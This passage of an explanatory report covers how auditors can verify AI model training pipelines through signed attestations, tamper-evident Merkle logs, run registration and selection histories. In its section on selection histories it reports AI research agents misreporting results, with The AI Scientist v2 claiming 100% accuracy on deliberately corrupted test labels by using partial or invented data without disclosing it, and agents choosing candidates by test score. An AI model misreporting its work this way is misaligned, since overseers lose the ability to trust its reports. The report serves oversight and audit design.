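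| GPU type and driver versions, hashed | Summary of basic tests, with hashes |
| Start and end times, checksum of the logs, hashes of the outputs | Permissions needed for the network, files and GPU |

In a position paper, Tan and colleagues propose putting the training claims into in-toto statements signed through Sigstore. They have not yet measured how many steps of known attacks the checks catch, how long the checks take, or how often they stop a harmless model.

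Even if candidate 17 came with all twelve claims, and all were true, the auditor would still not know which models were its parents or teachers, which other candidates the pipeline discarded, or who chose it and by what rule.

The hashed entries are also less private than they look. There are so few combinations of GPU type and driver version that a competitor could hash each one and look for a match. A developer can prevent this by adding a secret random value before hashing and revealing the value only to the auditor.

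### Why the chain can stop at the parent

A model typically goes through at least three stages (Google, 2025). One team trains a large foundation model, a second team fine-tunes it, and the fine-tuned model goes into an application. Each stage could have its own attestation, but none of the common frameworks requires one for every stage.

Candidate 17's attestation gives the hash of base model B, so a recipient can tell which file the pipeline started from, but it doesn't describe how B was trained. SLSA's levels apply to a single build, so candidate 17 could reach Level 3 even if B were an anonymous upload with no attestation. SLSA doesn't require a product's dependencies to reach a level before the product can, because that requirement would force developers to secure the whole supply chain from the beginning, and one slow supplier would block everyone downstream.

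That is a sensible compromise for a program with hundreds of small libraries. It is less satisfactory for a fine-tuned model, because most of what candidate 17 can do comes from B, the unverified part.

OMS signatures have the same limit. Each covers only the files it lists, and fine-tuning produces new weights files, so B's signature can't apply to candidate 17. A well-designed pipeline would verify B's signature before training, but candidate 17's signature wouldn't show whether it had. The pipeline could record that check in a separate statement. The claim types in the in-toto catalogue include a verification summary, in which a party signs the outcome of a SLSA check. If B came with SLSA provenance, the pipeline could sign a summary for B and list the summary's hash among candidate 17's inputs.

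CoSAI describes three stages of maturity for model signing. In the first, developers sign each model as a sealed package, which is roughly what NVIDIA does. In the second, they link each model's signature to those of its dependencies. In the third, they add detailed claims that software can check against a policy. Even at the third stage, a company can't write the missing attestations for another organisation's model. Most of the links that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced led to other organisations. An auditor can follow such a chain only until it reaches an organisation that signed nothing.

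### What a signature proves

A valid signature on candidate 17's attestation proves only that someone with the training platform's private key signed that exact statement. The statement could still be false, since the run might never have happened or might have used data besides data mix 17.

SLSA's list of past attacks includes one on Codecov, which makes tools for testing software. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the product. Provenance would have shown that the file hadn't come from the expected build. Another attack on the list, against the network management software company SolarWinds, is much harder to stop. Attackers got inside the build platform and added malicious code during each build. A platform compromised this way can sign a false account of its own work. For candidate 17, the equivalent would be an intruder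 adding test questions to data mix 17 after the platform has hashed it. The attestation would still list c07d, and all four of the shop's checks would pass.

CoSAI argues that to hide their involvement, attackers would have to compromise several systems, such as the one that trains the model and the one that signs the claims. This is true only if the signing system does some checking of its own. If it signs whatever the training platform sends, an attacker only has to compromise the platform.

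Having different parties sign different facts helps. The training platform could sign candidate 17's inputs, and a separate evaluation team could sign the candidate's scores after running the tests on its own machines. An agent that controlled the training platform could still lie about the data but could not forge the evaluation team's signature. Special chips can also sign a measurement of the software that ran, although this moves some of the trust to the chip's manufacturer.

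If a signer lies, CoSAI's remedy is for recipients to trust that signer less in future. The signature doesn't help them discover the lie, but once they have, the signer can't easily deny having made the statement. CoSAI overstates the protection for developers when it says that signing makes them immune to claims of negligence. A signed record that candidate 17 was trained on an outdated refund rule could be a customer's best evidence for such a claim.

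### Signatures that have to last for years

An auditor may need to check candidate 17's attestation many years after the run, perhaps because a model descended from it is still in use. Most signatures today use RSA, ECDSA or EdDSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break by working out the private key from the public one. The US standards agency NIST therefore proposed deprecating all three after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026).

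Officials gave another reason to hurry in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A day later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and separate from research that Anthropic had just published. The centre's chief technology officer declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

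The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to remove several methods, including some widely used to sign software. Its guidance doesn't say these methods are broken, and it suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. The company has no reason to discard candidate 17's signature now, but it can't find out whether the discovery affects the signing algorithm.

If a signature algorithm fails, the danger is forgery rather than the exposure of old secrets. An attacker could work out the private key, write a new statement and date it 2026. An auditor in 2036 might then have two attestations for candidate 17 that list different data, both with valid signatures. Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't prevent this by themselves, because an expired certificate still contains the public key that the attacker needs.

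The auditor could tell the two apart with proof that one existed before the algorithm failed, such as an entry in a public log or a copy an outsider has kept since 2026. The company can also sign its old records again with a newer algorithm, but it has to do so while the old signatures are still trustworthy, or it might sign a forgery. The hashes inside the records should last longer, because NIST plans to keep approving symmetric methods of sufficient strength, a group that includes SHA-256.

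The choice of newer algorithm is not obvious. NIST's main replacement for signatures, ML-DSA, relies on mathematical structures called lattices. One of four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November 2026 describes new methods that a quantum computer could use against ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the methods pose no immediate threat, and the NSA still recommends the lattice standards. However, Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in those standards.

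If a record has to last decades, the company could therefore sign it twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hash functions. If auditors required both signatures, a forger would have to break both algorithms. Signature size is no obstacle. By Regenscheid's figures, the smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for 3,072-bit RSA, so its signatures for all 40 candidates would take up less than 100 kilobytes.

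## Append-only logs that reveal tampering

A valid signature doesn't show when the company signed a statement, or whether it has signed a different one since. After the complaints about candidate 17, the company could delete the original attestation, sign a new one that lists a cleaner data mix, and date it to the Saturday of the run. An append-only log makes this detectable. The company can add entries, but if it changes or deletes an old one, anyone who kept a fingerprint of the earlier log can tell.

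### Hash chains

The simplest log of this kind is a hash chain. Each entry gets a link, which is a hash of the previous link and the new entry together:

*C*<sub>i</sub> = hash(*C*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the record of run *i*, *C*<sub>i</sub> is its link, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Suppose the pipeline logs its 40 runs this way, and an engineer later edits the seed in *r*<sub>17</sub>. The edit changes *C*<sub>17</sub> and, because each link is an input to the next, every later link up to *C*<sub>40</sub>. An auditor who wrote down *C*<sub>40</sub> on Sunday night will find that the edited log gives a different value.

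If nobody has kept a separate copy of the latest hash, an engineer who edits run 17 of 40 can hide the change by recomputing the last 24 links, which takes a fraction of a second. Chains are also slow to check, because confirming that run 17 is in the log requires every later entry. That hardly matters for 40 runs, but in a log of 80 million events an auditor would need 40 million hashes on average to confirm one event, according to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009).

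### A Merkle tree over eight runs

With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs only a few hashes. The pipeline hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For the first eight runs, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Records | *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>8</sub> | *h*<sub>3</sub> = hash(0 ‖ *r*<sub>3</sub>) |
| Pairs | *h*<sub>1–2</sub>, *h*<sub>3–4</sub>, *h*<sub>5–6</sub>, *h*<sub>7–8</sub> | *h*<sub>3–4</sub> = hash(1 ‖ *h*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>4</sub>) |
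| Fours | *h*<sub>1–4</sub>, *h*<sub>5–8</sub> | *h*<sub>1–4</sub> = hash(1 ‖ *h*<sub>1–2</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>3–4</sub>) |
| Root | *h*<sub>1–8</sub> | *h*<sub>1–8</sub> = hash(1 ‖ *h*<sub>1–4</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>5–8</sub>) |

The 0 marks a hash of a record and the 1 marks a hash of two other hashes, so nobody can pass off one as the other.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. Suppose the auditor has the root and a copy of run 3's record. The company sends three hashes: *h*<sub>4</sub>, *h*<sub>1–2</sub> and *h*<sub>5–8</sub>. The auditor then:

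1. hashes the record to get *h*<sub>3</sub>;
2. combines *h*<sub>3</sub> with *h*<sub>4</sub> to get *h*<sub>3–4</sub>;
3. combines *h*<sub>1–2</sub> with that to get *h*<sub>1–4</sub>;
4. combines that with *h*<sub>5–8</sub> and compares the result with the root.

If even one character of the record has changed, the last step gives the wrong value. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven records, which may be confidential. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Candidate 17's proof in the full log of 40 runs would need six hashes.

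A consistency proof shows that an old log is contained in the new one. Suppose the auditor saved the root, hash(1 ‖ *h*<sub>1–4</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>5–6</sub>), when the log had six entries. Now the log has eight entries, and the company sends *h*<sub>1–4</sub>, *h*<sub>5–6</sub> and *h*<sub>7–8</sub>. The auditor computes the old root from the first two values and the new root from all three. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both logs. If an engineer had altered run 3 in between, *h*<sub>1–4</sub> would need one value for the old root and another for the new one, so no single set of hashes would pass.

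Crosby and Wallach tested such a tree on four million events from their department's servers, replayed 20 times to make 80 million. Inclusion proofs for random events averaged 3,100 bytes, and consistency proofs took 1,200 to 2,500 bytes, depending on how far apart the two versions were. The proofs were longer than the calculation above suggests, partly because each 20-byte hash came with 20 bytes of searchable labels. One processor core added 1,750 signed entries per second, which would be enough for run records but not for a pipeline that logged every batch of many parallel jobs.

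The labels help the auditor find out what else the pipeline tried. An entry might have the label "failed safety test", and each node above it shows whether any entry below that node has the label. Because the hashes cover the labels, the company can return every failed run with a proof that it left none out. This works only if the pipeline labelled the runs correctly. A company can use the same method to delete old entries and prove that it kept the ones it had to keep. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted 98% of four million events, and the tree shrank to 2.3% of its original size.

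### Who keeps the root

All these proofs depend on the auditor having the right root. If only the company keeps the root, an engineer can change run 3, rebuild the tree and give the auditor the new root, and every proof will succeed. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Merkle log for the actions of AI agents on personal computers. The paper acknowledges that someone with full administrator access could stop the software, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree, and that preventing this would take special hardware and copies of the root held elsewhere.

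The company could also keep two logs, a clean one for the auditor and the real one for its engineers, and each would pass every consistency check. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that this lie is hard to maintain because each person will expect later versions of their log to contain what they have already seen, so the company has to keep the two logs apart forever. The auditor and an engineer would discover the lie the first time they compared roots, but getting them to do so is hard in practice.

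One solution is to publish the root where everyone can see it and nobody can edit it, such as in a newspaper, which Crosby and Wallach mention as a way to date documents. The company could print Sunday night's root as 64 characters in a small advertisement. The advertisement would also show that candidate 17's record existed before any later failure of the signature algorithm.

Another solution is to have outside organisations, called witnesses, sign each root. Before signing, a witness asks for a consistency proof from the last root it signed for that log. It stores only that root, so it needs few resources to run. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds a log and witnesses to a directory of encryption keys with fewer than 500 lines of code, and collecting the signatures takes less than a second.

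Valsorda's software accepts a root once two of three witnesses have signed it. Any two pairs of witnesses share a member, so the operator could get two conflicting logs accepted only if the shared witness signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. However, one of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, which also runs the directory. A dishonest Geomys could have Google's TrustFabric team sign one version and the VPN company Mullvad sign the other, then sign both itself, and neither outsider would see anything wrong. If candidate 17's company adopted a two-of-three rule, all three witnesses should therefore be independent of the company.

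Public witnesses are still fairly new. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small dedicated devices run by volunteers around the world. Witnesses check that a log only grows and that everyone sees the same version, but they don't check the contents of its entries, so they would sign a log that lists the wrong dataset for candidate 17.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, a signed file that links the bank's web address to its public key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, a thief could get a valid certificate for the bank's address.

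Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe how the logs work in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. An authority submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack one. The bank's staff watch the logs and can have any certificate they didn't order cancelled. If a log issues a timestamp and then leaves out the certificate, the timestamp is evidence against the log's operator. The logs make it hard to use a bad certificate in secret, but they don't prevent one from being issued. Laurie and colleagues leave the problem of conflicting versions of a log to other mechanisms and say that, without these, people have to trust each log.

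The system gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log every certificate, since an unlogged one may be useless. A similar rule for AI models would work less well. If customers refused any model without an inclusion proof, the company would have to log candidate 17, the model they receive. But customers never receive the other 39 candidates, so their refusals couldn't force the company to log those.

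A bad entry would also be harder to spot. The bank knows which certificates it ordered, but outsiders have no list of the datasets that candidate 17 should have used. An auditor has to compare the entries with other evidence, and someone has to pay for that work. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a review of log-based transparency, cites a study of English local authorities that found that accountability weakened after a duty to publish data replaced formal audits.

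### Atlas

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, apply these ideas to the whole process of making a model. In their system, a program called an attestation client runs alongside each stage of the pipeline. For candidate 17's training run, it would work like this:

1. The client hashes base model B, data mix 17 and the other inputs, and asks a verification service to check them.
2. The training code runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the computer that the processor isolates from other software, including the machine operator's. The processor also produces signed evidence of which software started there.
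3. The client records the settings and the operations that transform the inputs, and hashes the finished weights.
4. It signs the whole record with a key generated inside the protected area.
5. It sends the signed record to the log.

The signed record also contains the hash of each input's attestation. An auditor can follow these hashes from candidate 17 back to the attestation of how the company prepared data mix 17, and from there to earlier stages.

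The log can hold everything in one Merkle tree or use a separate tree for each pipeline. With separate trees, the training tree includes the root of the data-preparation tree, and the evaluation tree includes the root of the training tree, so the trees form a hash chain. If someone changed an old data-preparation entry, that tree's root would no longer match the value in the training tree. An auditor who has already checked the earlier trees doesn't need to search them again.

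The verification service first checks who signed the artifact's record and whether the artifact's hash matches a known good value. It then checks the evidence from the processor, and finally traces the artifact's history as far back as the auditor's policy requires. The prototype's log is a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's public log software, and the signed records use C2PA's format.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer in all cases, mostly because of the time needed to generate the records. At that rate, Atlas would add at most $96 to the $1,200 bill for candidate 17's weekend. Reusing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary, and both models are far smaller than today's large language models,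 so the overhead for those is still uncertain.

The design has three weaknesses that matter for an audit. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the log's operator is honest, yet they expect some model vendors to run their own logs. An auditor who distrusts the vendor can't make that assumption, so a vendor's log would need outside witnesses too. The prototype protects code on the main processor and data moving to and from the GPU, but it offers little evidence about what happens on the GPU itself, where most of candidate 17's training takes place. Spoczynski and colleagues also leave training across several protected machines for future work.

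The third weakness is that hashes of the inputs and outputs show which files existed before and after the run, but not that the run produced the outputs from those inputs. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) presents EVOLVE, a system that aims to fill this gap. It uses trusted hardware to produce evidence that the operation ran and that only its latest execution influenced the reported output.

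Intel has since released Atlas's command-line tool as open source, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) connects it to software that uses GPUs to check large models faster. But the documentation for version 0.3.0 of Atlas CLI still warns that the code is unstable and not intended for production.

Rekor, by contrast, is already in public use. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announces a redesigned version that is cheaper to run and that companies can also host privately. The new version doesn't store attestations, so a company that logs candidate 17's attestation must keep its own copy. Sigstore described support for witnesses as coming soon, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists it as part of the design.

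### Public logs, private logs and blockchains

A company can put its entries in a public log, or keep a private log and send only the roots to witnesses. It can also publish the roots, as FG-Trac does, on a blockchain, which is an append-only log that many computers maintain together.

| Option | Cost | What outsiders see | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log | Little for the company; storage and bandwidth for the operator | Every entry, or a hash of it, and its timing | The operator, or enough of its witnesses |
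| Private log with outside witnesses | A small server and some upkeep | Roots and the number of entries | Enough of the witnesses |
| Roots on a public blockchain | Usually a fee for each root, plus the private log | Roots and their timing | Enough of the computers that maintain the blockchain |

Popular public logs get large. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that one retired certificate log exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item. Run records would take up far less space, so secrecy is a bigger problem than size. Even if the company publishes only hashes, competitors could count its entries and see when it trains. Hashes of simple records, such as GPU types and driver versions, would also need to include a secret random value.

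Because the log holds hashes, the company also has to keep the original records. If it loses one, the auditor can see that an entry exists but can't read it. Valsorda makes the same point about the key directory, where losing an original key would look exactly like hiding a malicious one. The company should therefore save each record before it logs the hash.

For most companies, a private log with outside witnesses seems the best choice. It keeps the entries confidential, and the witnesses can prevent the company from showing different versions to different people. A blockchain is useful if the company and the auditor can't agree on any witnesses. The company then has to name its blockchain account in advance, and the auditor has to check that every root published there belongs to the same log. Otherwise, the company could publish the roots of two different logs from two accounts and show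 each auditor only one of them.

### Runs that nobody entered

A log preserves false entries along with true ones, but it stops the company from quietly replacing a false entry later. Honest mistakes also stay in the log, so an engineer who finds one should add a correction that refers to the original entry. The auditor will then see both.

Missing entries are harder to deal with. Suppose the pipeline trained a 41st candidate that did badly on safety tests, and nobody logged it. The tree over the other 40 would still be valid, and so would its proofs.

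A partial remedy is to make the pipeline register each run before it gets any computing power. Certificate Transparency similarly lets an authority announce a certificate before issuing it. The pipeline would log the hashes of the planned inputs, the settings, the number of GPUs and a time limit. The scheduler, which assigns GPUs to jobs, would release the GPUs only after checking an inclusion proof against a root signed by witnesses. When the run ended, the pipeline would add a second entry with the hashes of the results or a note that the run had crashed. If run 23 had a registration but no second entry, the auditor would know to ask about it.

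The auditor could then compare the log with the company's computing use. Run 17 used 8 GPUs for 2 hours and 35 minutes, or about 21 GPU-hours. Forty runs like it would use about 827. If the cloud provider's bill showed 889 GPU-hours for the weekend, about 62 would be unaccounted for, enough to train three more candidates.

The totals will never match exactly, because GPUs sit idle between jobs and engineers run short tests. If the auditor ignored differences of up to 5%, the company could hide two full candidates among the 40. Registering evaluations and test jobs as well would shrink the unexplained difference.

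The comparison also needs a measurement that the company can't easily change. A cloud provider's bill is fairly good evidence, since the provider wants to charge for every hour. If the company owns its GPUs, the figures come from its own scheduler, and an engineer who can bypass the scheduler may also be able to keep a job out of the figures. The company could also rent GPUs from a second provider and hide that bill from the auditor.

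Some models take so little computing to produce that they would never stand out. Merging candidates 17 and 31, for example, requires no training and can be done on an ordinary processor. A registered job could also train two models and report only one, particularly if the pipeline had requested more time than one model needs. To catch this, the auditor could compare each job's running time with the number of training steps in its record. A job that ran twice as long as similar ones would be worth investigating, although a slow disk could also cause this.

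## Recording discarded candidates and how the winner was chosen

To find out why the pipeline released candidate 17, an auditor needs a selection history, which is a record of all the candidates, their scores, and the rule or decision used to choose among them. A log of every run from the weekend isn't enough, because it doesn't show how the winner was chosen. The auditor also needs the other 39 candidates' scores because the highest of 40 scores usually overstates a candidate's actual performance, and the other scores help estimate by how much.

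### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose all 40 candidates have a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that each would get 80% right on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The pipeline scores each one on 1,000 questions. The standard error, which is the typical gap between such a score and the true accuracy, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

or 1.26 percentage points. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that one candidate scores less than *z* standard errors above 80%. If the candidates' errors are independent, all 40 stay below that level with probability Φ(*z*)<sup>40</sup>, which is therefore also the probability that the best score does. The average of this distribution is about 2.16 standard errors, so the expected best score is

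80 + 2.16 × 1.26 ≈ 82.7%

The company would advertise 82.7% for a model that is no better than the others. This inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, and for 200 candidates the expected best score is about 83.5%.

In practice the errors overlap. All 40 candidates answer the same questions and descend from the same base model, so they tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, every score rises together, which doesn't help any candidate pull ahead. Only the errors that candidates don't share produce a lucky winner. If the correlation between two candidates' errors is ρ, the expected best score is

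80 + 2.16 × 1.26 × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.7, that is 81.5%. But if the pipeline uses each test score to design the next candidate, it can gradually fit the test, and the inflation can exceed 2.7 points even when all candidates share a test.

Candidates usually differ in true accuracy too, so candidate 17 could be the best of the 40 and still be overrated. The auditor can use the spread of all 40 scores to estimate how much of its lead is real. Ignoring the overlap, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 1.26 points. If the observed standard deviation is 1.3, luck explains nearly all of candidate 17's lead over the average candidate. If it is 3, chance accounts for only 1.6 of the variance of 9, so about 82% of the lead is probably real.

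### What a selection history contains

For candidate 17, it could look like this, with invented values:

| Item | Entry | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | 40 models, each with the hash of its weights | The auditor doesn't know how many rivals the winner had |
| Every score | Candidate 17: 71% on test set version 3, evaluation commit 41ab, with the result for each question | The auditor can't tell a real lead from a lucky one |
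| Each look at the test data | 52 requests: 40 final scores and 12 during training | The pipeline may have tuned its models to the test |
| Selection rule and when it was fixed | Highest accuracy among candidates that refuse at least 95% of harmful requests; fixed on Friday at 18:00 | Someone may have lowered the threshold on Sunday so that candidate 17 would pass |
| Failed runs | One further run stopped after 40 minutes, out of memory | A crash looks the same as a deleted bad result |
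| Overrides | An engineer excluded candidate 8, which scored 72%, because its answers were too long | The rule and the scores don't explain the outcome |

Each score needs a hash of the test data because an agent might not use the data it was given. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research projects from idea to finished paper. In one experiment, the systems had to train a model to label sequences of symbols, but the researchers had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 20% flipped, even a perfect model should have scored about 80%, yet The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two of those runs. Luo and colleagues found that in such runs it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and the final papers sometimes did not mention this.

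### Keeping weights, recipes or scores

A company can keep every candidate's weights, only the recipes (data, code and settings), or only the scores. For 40 models with four billion weights each, at two bytes per weight, the choice looks like this:

| What the company keeps | Storage | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights, recipes and scores | About 323 GB | Put new questions to any candidate |
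| Recipes and scores | About 3 GB | Retrain a candidate for up to $30, which gives a similar model but not the same one |
| Scores only | 5 kilobytes for right or wrong on each question; 80 MB with full answers | Estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck |

The figure for recipes includes 40 megabytes per candidate for the run's record and 40 for its training text, which is enough even if no two candidates share any data. The figure for full answers is based on 2 kilobytes per answer.

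Scores alone wouldn't help much with the complaints about candidate 17. To find out whether candidate 22 also gives bad advice about refunds, the auditor has to run it on refund questions, unless the original test included them.

At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, the weights would cost $6.40 a month to store. Retraining all 40 candidates could cost $1,200, which would pay for more than 15 years of storage, so a company with models this small should keep the weights. Adapters would cost even less to store, since rank 8 adapters for all 40 candidates might take up little more than a gigabyte.

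Large models are harder to store. Forty models with 400 billion weights each would take up 32 terabytes and cost $640 a month. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weights of the top five and a few others picked at random, and only the recipes and scores for the rest. The random ones matter because the top five may have nearly the same data and settings, which makes them poor comparisons for an auditor looking for a cause.

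### Choosing by test score

Researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose among candidates, and score only the winner on the third (the test set). The pipeline that produced candidate 17 chose it by its test score, so that score of 71% probably includes some luck.

Automated research systems do this too, as Luo and colleagues showed by manipulating test scores. They had each system carry out 20 research projects and took five candidates from each project's log. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best candidate got the worst score, and left the other scores alone. For each project, they ran the system's selection step 10 times with the original scores and 10 times with the reversed ones, giving 200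 trials of each per system.

| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

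The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate almost half the time when that candidate had the best test score, whereas a selector that ignored test scores would have made the same choices in both conditions. In real projects the effect on which candidate wins is probably smaller, since validation and test scores rarely rank candidates in opposite orders. But the winner's test score is still inflated, and a reader of the final paper would mistake it for an independent check.

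In the original condition, one candidate was best on every measure, yet Agent Laboratory chose a different one in 21.5% of trials and The AI Scientist v2 did so in 18%. An auditor therefore can't work out from the scores and instructions which candidate a language model chose. The pipeline has to save each choice when the model makes it.

### Attempts that go unrecorded

Even a careful project can leave some attempts out of its records. Ryan (2026), in *Conformal Kelly*, describes how an AI agent searched for a rule to set how much to invest in each of eight funds. The agent scored about 200 configurations on prices from 2016 to 2021, but its results file has only 47 rows. Of these, 33 record decisions to keep or discard an experiment, two record the final configurations, and 12 cover blocks of follow-up tests. Most of the configurations without their own row were quick trials inside an experiment.

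Ryan discloses the gap, but an auditor with only the file might have assumed that 47 was the total number of attempts. If attempts were independent, the best result of 47 would be about 2.2 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 200 about 2.7, so even a rough count is useful. Missing entries matter more if the auditor wants to know why the agent abandoned an idea.

*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) argues that AI tools make such gaps the default because another attempt takes seconds, the AI doesn't remember earlier ones, and each attempt in a chat feels like a refinement of the last. Ashton writes that with older methods, an analyst had to make an effort to leave no trail. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but its point about memory fits the case of the agent that seemed to forget the rule against using GPT-4o mini.

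Companies can also withhold attempts on purpose. Chatbot Arena is a website that scores models by having visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

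Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference is within the margin of error. That is correct, but a company that picks the best of many scores benefits from this error. The margins were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high on average.

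LMArena, which runs the site, simulated 50 variants with 3,000 votes each and found an inflation of about 11 points. The two estimates are compatible, because more votes make each score more precise. The inflation also shrinks as new votes come in after the release. If old and new votes count equally, 3,000 new votes would halve it.

Singh and colleagues' own simulation is less convincing. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in LMArena's defence, points out that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. It argues that finding the variant people really prefer is part of a benchmark's job. The criticism of the numbers is fair, but outsiders can't separate luck from real differences without the other variants' scores. Willison, a software developer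 who blogs about AI, complained that LMArena's first reply skipped over these unpublished scores.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena (2025) adopted a milder rule. If a company tests more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score is provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. The site still sent results for unreleased models privately to the company. A later policy from Arena (2026) requires companies to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release. This helps readers identify the model behind a score, but not how many others the company tried.

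### What discarded versions can reveal

Discarded versions can also help an auditor learn how a pipeline makes progress. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and instructions but not its underlying language model. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A language model reads the parent's log from a failed task and proposes an improvement, which the parent implements by editing its own code. The system then tests the new version on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20% to 50%.

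The archive keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, including those that score poorly, and links each to its parent. The researchers describe the archive as a traceable lineage that people can review.

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the project's public logs for such a review, mainly to test whether each edit fixed the failure that had prompted it. The system usually picked that failure at random from everything the parent got wrong, so the parent's other failures are a fair comparison. Across 145 edits, the new version solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The edits therefore showed no sign of targeting the failure. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points.

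A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. A simulation applied the system's own selection rules to edits that individually help or harm but have no effect on average. The median best score was 51%, close to the real 50%. Selection alone could explain the rise, although the simulation took its settings from the same runs and doesn't rule out other explanations. The final agent also scored 28.9% on a second benchmark that played no part in its selection, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, so its improvement wasn't just luck in scoring.

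An auditor with only the winner's ancestors couldn't have done this analysis, because most of those ancestors are edits that worked out well. The failed attempts mattered too. In some rounds, the system told the agent to stop running out of context. Those rounds produced 34 attempts, only six of which were fully tested. All six ran out of context less often than their parents, compared with about a third of the fully tested versions from other rounds. Counting every attempt, the success rate was 18% with the instruction and 13% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

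Pipelines can also use such archives themselves. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticises earlier systems for using the archive only as a leaderboard, and instead lets an agent learn from how a version on another branch handled the same task. An auditor who compares candidates 17 and 22 does something similar.

### Preregistration and sealed tests

The company can guard against convenient changes to the selection rule by preregistering it, which means committing to it before any scores exist. For candidate 17, it would write down the test set, the scoring code, the 95% threshold and the tie-breaking method, then put a hash of the document in its append-only log on Friday evening.

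Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for studies of how AI agents behave, covering exact model versions, full prompts, statistical tests and the treatment of refused answers. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested in 2,430 set-ups whether language models' estimates drift towards a number the models have just been shown. The estimates drifted strongly towards the number in some set-ups and strongly away from it in others, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion.

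A company could get around preregistration by running the pipeline first and then registering a rule that favours the model it already likes. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many prompts the researchers tried beforehand and which models they tested. Readers have to trust the answers unless they can check them against a log of registered runs.

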